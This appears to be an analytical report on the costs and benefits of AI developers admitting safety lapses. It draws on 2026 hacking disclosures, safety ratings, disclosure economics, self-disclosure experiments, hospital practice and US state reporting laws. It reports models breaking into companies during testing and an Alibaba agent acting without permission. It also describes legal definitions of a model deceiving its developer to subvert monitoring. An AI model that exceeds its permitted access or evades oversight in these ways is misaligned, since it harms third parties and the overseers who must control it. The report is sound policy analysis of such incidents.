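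The milder charge, that OpenAI tried to benefit from a real failure, has better support. Its post referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. A week later Altman was in Washington to argue for releasing the company's latest model quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Newton accepted that a company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubted that the benefit could outweigh the harm of appearing unable to control its models.

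Anthropic also faced suspicion that its disclosure was marketing, even though the details did little to promote Claude as a hacking model. Anthropic wrote that Claude had used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and had found no complex vulnerabilities, and it classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the worry was real or marketing, and Tom's Hardware wondered whether Anthropic was trying to stop OpenAI from getting all the attention. By October, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said in its introduction that later disclosers had "jumped on the bandwagon".

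Only a company that admits a lapse can be accused of advertising it, so this suspicion is part of the disclosure penalty. It reduces B, the trust that an admission earns. If such admissions help to sell models, B also includes some revenue, but only for lapses that make a model look powerful, not for lapses such as running a test three days late.

### What others gained

The best argument for OpenAI's disclosure is that it prompted Anthropic to search its records. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the earliest incident Anthropic found dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection until the search. Anthropic then urged other developers to search their records, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own in early August.

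Some of the benefits did not depend on publicity. OpenAI could have told Hugging Face privately, and it could have told the supplier about the software flaws its models had exploited without naming a victim. But publication matters most to people who do not know they have the same problem. A private report to Hugging Face would have given Anthropic no reason to look through its own test runs.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, argued in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure and joint repair. He thought the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they expected automatic punishment for reporting them. His colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where a manufacturer often knows about a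 defect that customers and regulators cannot see. Parker thought a good system needs both incentives to disclose and credible consequences for companies that fail to act.

Within two days of OpenAI's post, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would set penalties of up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors cited the incident. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. Either law would also apply to developers that don't disclose their lapses. OpenAI's disclosure may therefore have exposed the whole industry to the prospect of regulation, but that prospect does little to put OpenAI at a disadvantage to a rival that stayed silent.

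### Polls, customers and markets

Public opinion about AI was poor both before and after the disclosures. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,559 American adults on July 25–27, just after OpenAI's announcement, 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that in an earlier poll in the same series, from around the start of June, about three-quarters doubted AI's ability to make such decisions. If the questions were comparable, the incident made no visible difference. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that distrust had already been growing, with the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rising nine points to 36% between August 2025 and May 2026.

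Polls from the autumn also do not establish how the public received the disclosures. YouGov found in July that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in October (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In September, most respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The July stories could have caused that worry, but without an earlier measurement the poll cannot show that they did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, but that does not show whether people respect a company more or less for admitting a lapse.

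Even a clear fall in trust after July would be hard to interpret, because the public learned of the break-ins and the admissions at the same time. To separate their effects, a pollster would need to compare how people react to a developer that admits a lapse and to one that stays silent about the same lapse until someone else exposes it, which none of these polls did.

No public evidence links either disclosure to the loss of a particular customer. Williams's question about trusting OpenAI with sensitive data was a prediction of what businesses might do, and he made it before OpenAI published its full account.

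The investigation is the only cost with a dollar estimate. OpenAI's staff told the Black Hat audience that they had spent 3 million graphics-processor hours on it. Experts consulted by Forlini valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, with about $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the capacity from its existing research budget. Most of this cost came from the lapse rather than from disclosing it, since a company that kept quiet would still have needed to find out what its models had done.

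Investors could impose a much larger cost. Both companies were preparing to list their shares at expected valuations of more than $1 trillion, and Fortune's reporters suggested that the incidents could threaten those plans or lower OpenAI's listing price. A 1% change in a $1 trillion valuation is $10 billion, several hundred times the highest estimate of the investigation's cost. But neither company's shares were publicly traded in July, so there was no share price from which to judge investors' reaction.

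## Whether safety ratings reward or penalise candour

Polls and share prices could not separate the damage done by the July disclosures from the damage done by the incidents themselves. Safety ratings are more likely to separate the two, because graders ask the same questions of companies that admit lapses and companies that do not. The most useful one here is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute publishes the evidence its graders saw along with the grades.

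### How the Index produces a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator from system cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also send every company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned this time. The staff then set out the evidence for each company in grading sheets.

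Seven outside experts read the sheets. Each gives a single letter grade to every domain that matches their expertise, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves in that grade. The institute converts the letters to points (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F, with pluses and minuses in between), averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
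|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
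| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic came first partly because of its transparency. It was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how its models should behave. This is openness about how a product works, which differs from openness about mistakes. The experts also liked the detail of Anthropic's safety framework, but they criticised the company's military work and its retreat from the commitment to pause.

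### What graders did with unflattering facts

The experts' individual grades are confidential and cover whole domains, so outsiders cannot trace a grade to a single admission. The next best evidence is the wording of the indicators and the experts' published comments.

None of the 37 indicators directly measures whether a company followed its own safety framework. The domain on safety frameworks covers the published rules, such as whether they set measurable thresholds and specify who can stop a release. The domain on risk assessment covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", so an expert who follows that instruction will judge a test by its quality, whether or not it happened on the promised date. The domain's grading scale likewise includes validity, outside review and control of serious harms, but not punctuality or admissions.

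Three indicators concern incidents. The first, on risk governance, includes "transparent disclosure of their risk management approaches and incidents", so an expert could give a company credit for admitting a deviation. The second covers reporting serious incidents to governments and peers. The third covers a company's response to "publicly reported safety incidents" that caused or could have caused serious harm. A test that ran three days late is too minor for the second or third. The third also excludes any serious incident that a company keeps secret.

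As evidence of incident reporting for its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed commitments to notify governments, an agreement among developers to share information about threats, and reports on outsiders who misused the models. Anthropic's entry includes its reports on misuse but not its 2024 admission of late tests. OpenAI's entry does include one of the company's own failures, an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. In its survey response, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of the update as proof that it could quickly roll back a model. This let OpenAI present a lapse it had already admitted as evidence of a good response, though the effect on its grade is unknown.

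Graders for the Summer 2026 edition had an admitted lapse to consider. Anthropic had accidentally exposed the chain of thought while training Claude Opus 4.7, and the risk-assessment sheet lists this among the things the company had examined. The published comments on that domain do not mention it, and one expert praised Anthropic's evaluations of scheming and misalignment. The admission seems to have had no effect, good or bad.

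OpenAI fared worse with a less serious disclosure. It told the institute that outside testers had finished testing its model only after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely. In its summary, the institute criticised OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use "largely unassessed", and it recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. The same entry for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is "Not specified", and neither received a recommendation on this. Meta also answered, but its answer was favourable because its outside tests had finished before broad internal use.

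This is a small penalty for disclosure. OpenAI hadn't necessarily broken any rule of its own, but it gave an unflattering answer and drew criticism that two less forthcoming companies avoided. The criticism can't have hurt its rating much, because the institute still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, thanks to its broad set of tests and its work with outside evaluators.

Alibaba Cloud received credit in a similar position. One of its AI agents had acted without permission, and the experts thought that Alibaba had "properly addressed it". They also praised the company for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. The difference may be that Alibaba could point to a fix, whereas OpenAI had described a practice without saying that it had changed.

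Experts disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found too little evidence to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. All three companies still failed the governance domain.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so these grades don't show how the experts would treat the hacking incidents.

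### The same late test at two companies

Suppose two otherwise identical developers each run a round of dangerous-capability tests three days late. The delay harms nobody, and only one developer discloses it. The table applies the Summer 2026 definitions to both.

| Indicator | Developer that publishes | Developer that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Probably no change; a strict expert might mark it down | No change |
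| Pre-deployment external testing | A loss only if the delay affected outside testers before release | "Not specified" |
| Risk governance | Possible credit for disclosing the deviation | No change |
| Major safety incidents and response | No change, because no serious harm was likely | No change |
| Serious incident reporting | Probably no change; the event is too minor | No change |
| Whistleblowing track record | No change | A loss if an employee reveals the delay and the company retaliates |

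An open developer's possible loss and possible gain are both small. If four experts grade each domain and one lowers the developer's risk-assessment grade by one step (0.3 points), the domain average falls by 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 and the overall score by 0.075 ÷ 6 = 0.0125. If another expert raises its safety-framework grade by one step for its honesty, the two changes cancel out. Even if all four lowered the risk-assessment grade by one step, the overall score would fall by only 0.05.

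A small change in score can still change a company's letter grade when the score is near a boundary. OpenAI scored 2.28, just 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute calls the grade a C+ in one place. If two of the four experts had graded OpenAI one step higher in a single domain, it would have kept the C+ it held in the previous edition. A company that cares about its letter grade therefore has some reason to worry about giving unflattering answers, even though the average effect is tiny.

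The Index therefore adds almost nothing to what a company loses (A in the break-even rule) or the trust it gains (B) by admitting a minor deviation. It also adds little to what the company loses if the deviation is exposed, because no indicator specifically covers concealing a breach of the company's own rules.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, also rates developers' published safety frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Index takes its four safety-framework indicators from SaferAI but leaves the scoring to its own experts. Ratings of this kind also overlook violations. A company that breaks a rule has not changed the rule's text, so its score should stay the same. If the company responds by loosening the rule, as Anthropic did with the interval between its tests in 2024, its score could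 fall because of the revision, even though the ratings ignored the original violation.

Two trackers by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were last updated in September 2025, so they cannot show how raters treated the admissions of 2026. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers reveal about their models. Raters who score only transparency have little reason to mark a company down for an admission, but their scores also don't measure how bad the lapse was. The October 2023 and May 2024 editions, which the institute cites as related work, came out before Anthropic's first admission.

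### Whether ratings measure safety or disclosure

The main objection to all these ratings is that companies supply most of the evidence, so a cautious developer that publishes little could score below a careless one that writes long reports. The Index also includes results from benchmarks that outside researchers ran on the models, which do not depend on what companies say about themselves. Three of these benchmarks allow a rough check of the objection.

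| Company | Index score | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

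HELM Safety tests, among other things, whether a model refuses violent or fraudulent requests. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies forbid. The dashboard combines several tests, including ones for lying under pressure and resistance to hijacking. Alibaba's model did better than Google's on all three, although Alibaba's dashboard average leaves out one test. Yet Google's Index score is more than twice Alibaba's. Much of the gap comes from risk assessment, where Google published detailed evaluations and Alibaba published almost nothing.

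This partly supports the objection, but the experts regarded these benchmarks as tests of "basic functionality". A model that refuses crude requests may still be able to help a skilled person build a weapon. A developer that has never tested for this does not know how dangerous its model is, and deserves a low grade. However, a developer that has tested and kept the results private gets the same grade.

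The institute concedes most of this. It says that companies' control over disclosure makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It responded by choosing indicators that showed meaningful differences between companies, and by supplementing their documents with the survey and investigative journalism. The experts went further and argued that the industry needs external verification. That would help with this problem, but until it exists the Index can't detect a lapse that a company leaves out of an otherwise thorough system card.

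The Index therefore gives an F for risk assessment to a company that publishes almost nothing about its testing, but does not lower the grade of one that publishes 200 pages and omits one embarrassing paragraph. The risk of an F is enough to encourage developers to publish system cards. However, a developer deciding whether to admit a particular lapse is usually considering whether to leave it out of a longer report, which the Index does not penalise.

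Mistral complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) of a different problem, that the approach penalises open-source developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The benchmarks do not refute this, because they tested Mistral's model without any controls that customers might add. But the model came last on all three benchmarks, so it is hard to blame the failing grade on disclosure alone.

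### A top grade and "not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

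According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center for AI Safety made three charges against Anthropic. It said the company warns about AI systems that build better AI systems while presenting this work to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center says it is criticising the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct.

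Four months earlier the same company had led the Index. Some of the people involved in the Index also signed the statement, including Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies. Anthropic's model also had the best score on the Center's own dashboard among the eight models it tested for the Index.

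These judgements are compatible because the experts grade each company against an absolute standard, so a company can lead the Index and still fall well short of adequate safety. The institute concluded that even the strongest performers were far from adequate. Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, where an A is worth 4.0. In existential safety, the domain closest to the statement's first charge, it got a D+. Experts wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so good marks for governance and information sharing can outweigh a poor one there. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to a reader who thinks the risk of losing control of AI matters more than everything else.

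Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, argued that being the best of the group might not be enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he wrote that he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can do it more safely than your competitors, but he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary.

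None of the three charges concerns an admitted lapse. The late tests, the training errors and the July break-ins do not appear in the statement, so it is poor evidence that admitting lapses hurt Anthropic. It does suggest that a company can be penalised for being candid about the dangers of AI. The first charge depends on Anthropic's own warnings about self-improving AI, and critics could not have accused a company that dismissed the danger of the same hypocrisy. The signatories said they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" while its rivals join the same race. The Index, by contrast, rewards this kind of candour. One indicator gives credit to leaders who acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the experts criticised Mistral for playing them down.

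In October, before the statement existed, a policy advocate had similarly asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why anyone should trust the company after the leak of draft legislation it had circulated privately to lawmakers. Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer at the frontier raises standards for others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). The Index offers some support for the claim that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, but less for the claim that it raises their standards. One of the experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges.

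## What theory and experiments on self-disclosure predict

Ratings give developers little reason either to admit a particular lapse or to hide it. Economic theory suggests that silence could hurt them anyway, because people may assume the worst of a company that says nothing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold information about a product, and shows that buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year. One firm after another then finds that it does better by speaking, a process economists call "unravelling".

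Suppose customers would value five developers at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if they knew each one's safety record. Each developer can publish its true record or nothing, but cannot lie. If all five stay silent, customers value each at the average of 60, so the developers worth 100 and 80 gain by publishing. Customers then know that a silent developer is worth 60, 40 or 20, and value it at 40. The developer worth 60 therefore publishes too. Customers now value a silent developer at 30, so the one worth 40 also publishes. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer its record from its silence.

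### Why unravelling fails for safety lapses

Companies keep a lot of bad news to themselves, sometimes because releasing it would reduce their future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information they could release without reducing earnings, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One of his explanations was that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to release.

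In the example, suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having reviewed its own record, and that one that hasn't done so has nothing to publish. Customers cannot tell which developers have done a review. There are now ten equally likely cases, five with a review and five without. If the developers worth 40 and 20 stay silent even after a review, the silent cases are those two plus the five without a review, and their average value is

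(40 + 20 + 300) / 7 ≈ 51.

Silence is worth 51 to both developers, which is more than their true value, so they stay silent and unravelling stops there. If the chance of a review rises to 90%, the value of silence falls to about 34, so the developer worth 40 publishes and only the worst one stays silent.

Dye's disclosure model fits unpublished safety lapses much better than Milgrom's does, because outsiders cannot tell which silent developers have looked for lapses. That is why Redwood Research could mistake OpenAI's silence about training errors for success.

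Two other assumptions of the unravelling argument also fail for safety lapses. The argument assumes that disclosure is free, but an admission can contribute to a fine. It also assumes that the best firms disclose first and can prove their quality, but a developer with no lapses can only say that it has none, and a developer hiding a lapse can say the same.

An outside audit would help because outsiders would know that someone had reviewed the developer's conduct. A developer with a clean result could prove it, and one that kept its result private would look bad. Dye's later model, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has information, the worse the news must be for the firm to withhold it. The effect would still depend on what the auditor examines. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 cover material deviations,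 so outsiders might still learn nothing from a developer's silence about a test that ran three days late.

### Experiments on "stealing thunder"

Psychologists have studied whether bad news does less damage when the person or company it concerns reveals it first, a tactic that trial lawyers call stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two mock-trial experiments with college students. In the first, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second experiment, 148 students heard a negligence case in which the damaging fact was about the plaintiff's main witness. In one version, the witness revealed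 it himself. In both experiments the fact did significantly less harm when the side it hurt brought it up, apparently because the students found that side more credible.

The effect also appears when companies reveal bad news. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, gave 65 Dutch students a news story about a drug that caused headaches. In one version the manufacturer had announced the side effect, and in the other an outside agency had exposed it. The students could then order a free health-check disc from the same company. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59% (20 of 34) ordered the disc, compared with 13% (4 of 31) of the others.

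That is a very large difference from a very small sample, and bigger samples give more modest results. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a meta-analysis. It pools six experiments by the same researchers, including some they had left unpublished, with 1,573 participants in total. Participants read about a politician who had taken money from a prohibited donor, or a doctor who had given a patient poor care. Confessing, rather than being exposed by someone else, improved ratings of trustworthiness (r = 0.13), credibility (r = 0.09) and expertise (r = 0.08). On this scale, 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. An r of 0.13 means that confessing accounted for under 2% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings.

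### Admission compared with silence

These experiments mostly compare confessing with being exposed by someone else, but a developer with a secret lapse may never be found out. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) reviewed the early studies and found that, in the formal settings of courtrooms and politics, people did best when the bad news never came out, worse when they revealed it themselves, and worst when someone else did. It mentions one exception, an unpublished experiment in which a person recently diagnosed with a curable sexually transmitted disease asked for a date. 70% of participants agreed when the person volunteered the diagnosis, compared with 60% when it wasn't mentioned and 50% when someone else revealed it.

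Under the break-even rule, the usual pattern means that exposure does more harm than admission (E is greater than A − B), but admission still does some harm, so the decision depends on the chance of exposure. In the main experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 201 students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. The experiment had no group that heard nothing about the donation. If such a group had rated him 6 (an invented figure), confession would have lowered his rating by 1.25 points and exposure by 2.24, so confessing would be the better choice only if the chance of exposure were above 56%.

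When the politician also explained why he was coming forward, his rating rose further, to 5.63, which would lower the break-even chance to about 17%. Describing how his team had found the problem helped about as much. Across all six experiments, each kind of explanation made people trust the confessor more and find him slightly more credible, but did not make him seem more expert. This limits how much such explanations can help AI developers, because many lapses lead people to question whether the company is competent to control its models.

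The gain from admitting may also depend on the chance of exposure. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Krylova and colleagues in which people found a confession more credible when nobody else was likely to discover the offence. By this logic, Anthropic and OpenAI deserved more credit for admitting their training errors than OpenAI did for admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach. This effect could partly offset the temptation to hide lapses that only insiders can see, but it would have to be large to make admission the better choice. With A = 10, E = 40 and a 5% chance of exposure, the developer loses 2 on average by staying silent and 10 by admitting, so admission would have to gain it more than 8 in trust.

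### When the benefit disappears

The clearest limit on the benefits of self-disclosure is the audience's suspicion that it is a tactic. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that revealing damaging evidence first worked on mock jurors even without playing the evidence down. It stopped working once the opposing lawyer told them it was a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that self-disclosure by an organisation was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. After the hacking disclosures of July 2026, critics similarly told the public that OpenAI's post was public relations and Anthropic's was marketing. If the courtroom result carries over, those comments may have removed much of what the companies gained by coming forward.

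Some people distrust corporate confessions without being prompted to. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected written responses from 286 Koreans, some of whom dismissed such confessions as selfish and irresponsible. In a follow-up experiment with 426 people, confessing improved judgements of the company's ethics, but the company gained credibility only if it followed the confession with good corrective action. The pooled experiments on the politician and the doctor found no such dependence on corrective action. This may be because people expect more from a company than from an individual, though the studies differed in many other ways.

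A company's earlier reputation also affects how much it gains from self-disclosure. In two further experiments, Fennis and Stroebe found that self-disclosure helped only companies with a poor reputation. Well-regarded companies fared about the same whoever broke the news. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) found that companies with good reputations ended up with more trust after a confession than companies with bad ones. The two findings are compatible, because a well-regarded company can keep more trust overall while gaining less from confessing. A developer that relies on its reputation for safety may therefore gain less from an admission than one that people didn't trust.

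Studies conflict on which type of failure gives self-disclosure an advantage. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, with 273 Dutch participants, found an advantage when a product had caused harm. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018), with 180 Dutch participants, found no advantage in that case but did find one when the company had behaved immorally. The samples were probably too small to settle the question. The studies had about 34 and 45 people per combination of conditions, whereas an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.13 requires roughly 230 per group. They are therefore a weak basis for predicting whether the public will more readily forgive a technical error or a broken promise.

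Two other studies are closer to the case of a developer that has broken a rule. *How to tell the crisis* (2025) tested how people respond when companies disclose their own legal violations. Disclosure affected how severe the violation seemed and how angry people were, which in turn affected their attitudes to the company and their willingness to invest in it. The effect depended on the company's record of social responsibility. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that self-disclosure may not work equally well in Western and non-Western cultures.

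### Hospitals that disclose medical errors

Hospitals provide evidence about money and lawsuits that student ratings cannot. Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) uses the health system's records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the periods before and after the change.

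| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly rate of total liability costs fell by 59%. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that trend from the programme's effect. The hospital system had its own insurance company and often accepted legal responsibility itself, so the organisation that decided to disclose also kept the savings.

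A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some of the four hospitals and worse at none. In Massachusetts, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues) followed programmes at two academic medical centres and two of their community hospitals. Only 5% of the events led to claims or lawsuits, and the median payment was $75,000. However, 91% of the events did not qualify for compensation, so the low rate of claims and lawsuits partly reflects how mild or blameless most events were.

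The fear that disclosure brings lawsuits still has some support. *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007) modelled what would happen if disclosure became routine, and concluded that how much litigation would grow was a more pressing question than whether it would. The best real-world test is apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi studied these laws when 39 US states and the District of Columbia had passed them. They used eight years of insurance claims covering 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. Among physicians who regularly perform surgery, the laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or the average payment. Among the others, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

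McMichael and his co-authors think the difference comes from what patients already know. A surgical patient is more likely to be aware of the risks, so an apology reveals less. Other patients may learn of the doctor's mistake only from the apology. The Hugging Face breach and the training errors differ in the same way. The apology-law result suggests that a rule against using admissions in court won't necessarily protect the developers who make them, because people who learn of a lapse can look for other evidence.

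By contrast, Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to a summary in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Their data covered only cases that ended in a payment, so the result provides little evidence about whether the laws led more patients to sue. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 to promote disclosure. *Breaking the Silence* summarises evidence that disclosed cases there settled for much more than undisclosed ones, while the rate of claims did not change. Hospitals may have been more likely to disclose serious injuries, which would make settlements in disclosed cases larger even if disclosure itself did not.

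The hospital programmes with the best results combined disclosure with an offer of compensation, while apology laws protect only the apology. This evidence therefore supports admitting a lapse and repairing the harm more strongly than it supports admission alone.

### How AI developers differ from the people and firms studied

No published survey experiment appears to have tested how admitting a safety lapse affects trust in an AI company. Such an experiment would need to compare a developer admitting a lapse with someone else exposing it, which the 2026 polls did not do. It would also need a group that reads about the developer without any mention of the lapse, to show how much trust the developer loses by admitting a lapse that would otherwise have stayed secret. For now, predictions about AI companies are based on students' opinions of politicians, drug makers and insurers.

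Those students could not judge the offence themselves, so it made sense for them to rely on who had revealed it. Expert readers, such as Redwood's reviewer, can check the evidence, so they probably give less weight to the act of confessing and more to the accompanying analysis.

Most of the experiments describe a single offence. In one of Fennis and Stroebe's, a company that already had a warning for financial misconduct still benefited from confessing, which is mildly encouraging for developers with a poor record. But participants read about the old misconduct and the new confession in one sitting. None of the studies showed participants a company confessing to the same mistake three times in a year, as Anthropic did with its training errors. Repeated confessions could easily come to look like a substitute for fixing the problem.

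The harms were also limited. A headache or an improper donation is mostly over by the time someone confesses to it, and a hospital can pay the patient it has injured. A developer that admits it lost control of a powerful model may be revealing a danger that people did not know they faced and that could recur with the next model. If that danger is catastrophic, the developer cannot compensate people as a hospital can.

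## Which lapses US state laws require developers to report

The politicians and companies in the experiments on self-disclosure were free to keep quiet, but the law may require an AI developer to report a lapse. Staying silent is then itself a violation, and people have less reason to treat a report as a sign of honesty. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report some lapses, but these include few, if any, of the ones developers have admitted so far.

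### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty applies to "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
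3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

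The first three categories require actual harm. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model but nobody has been hurt yet, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, criticizes this requirement because governments and the public will already know about events that involve mass death or enormous damage. SB 53 uses a slightly broader definition to decide which employees its whistleblower rules protect. Under that definition, a theft of weights that damages only property also counts, but the developer still doesn't have to report it.

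### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

All frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, must report critical safety incidents, but the states can fine only large developers for not reporting them. The table compares SB 53, the amended New York law as given in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

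| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Already | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
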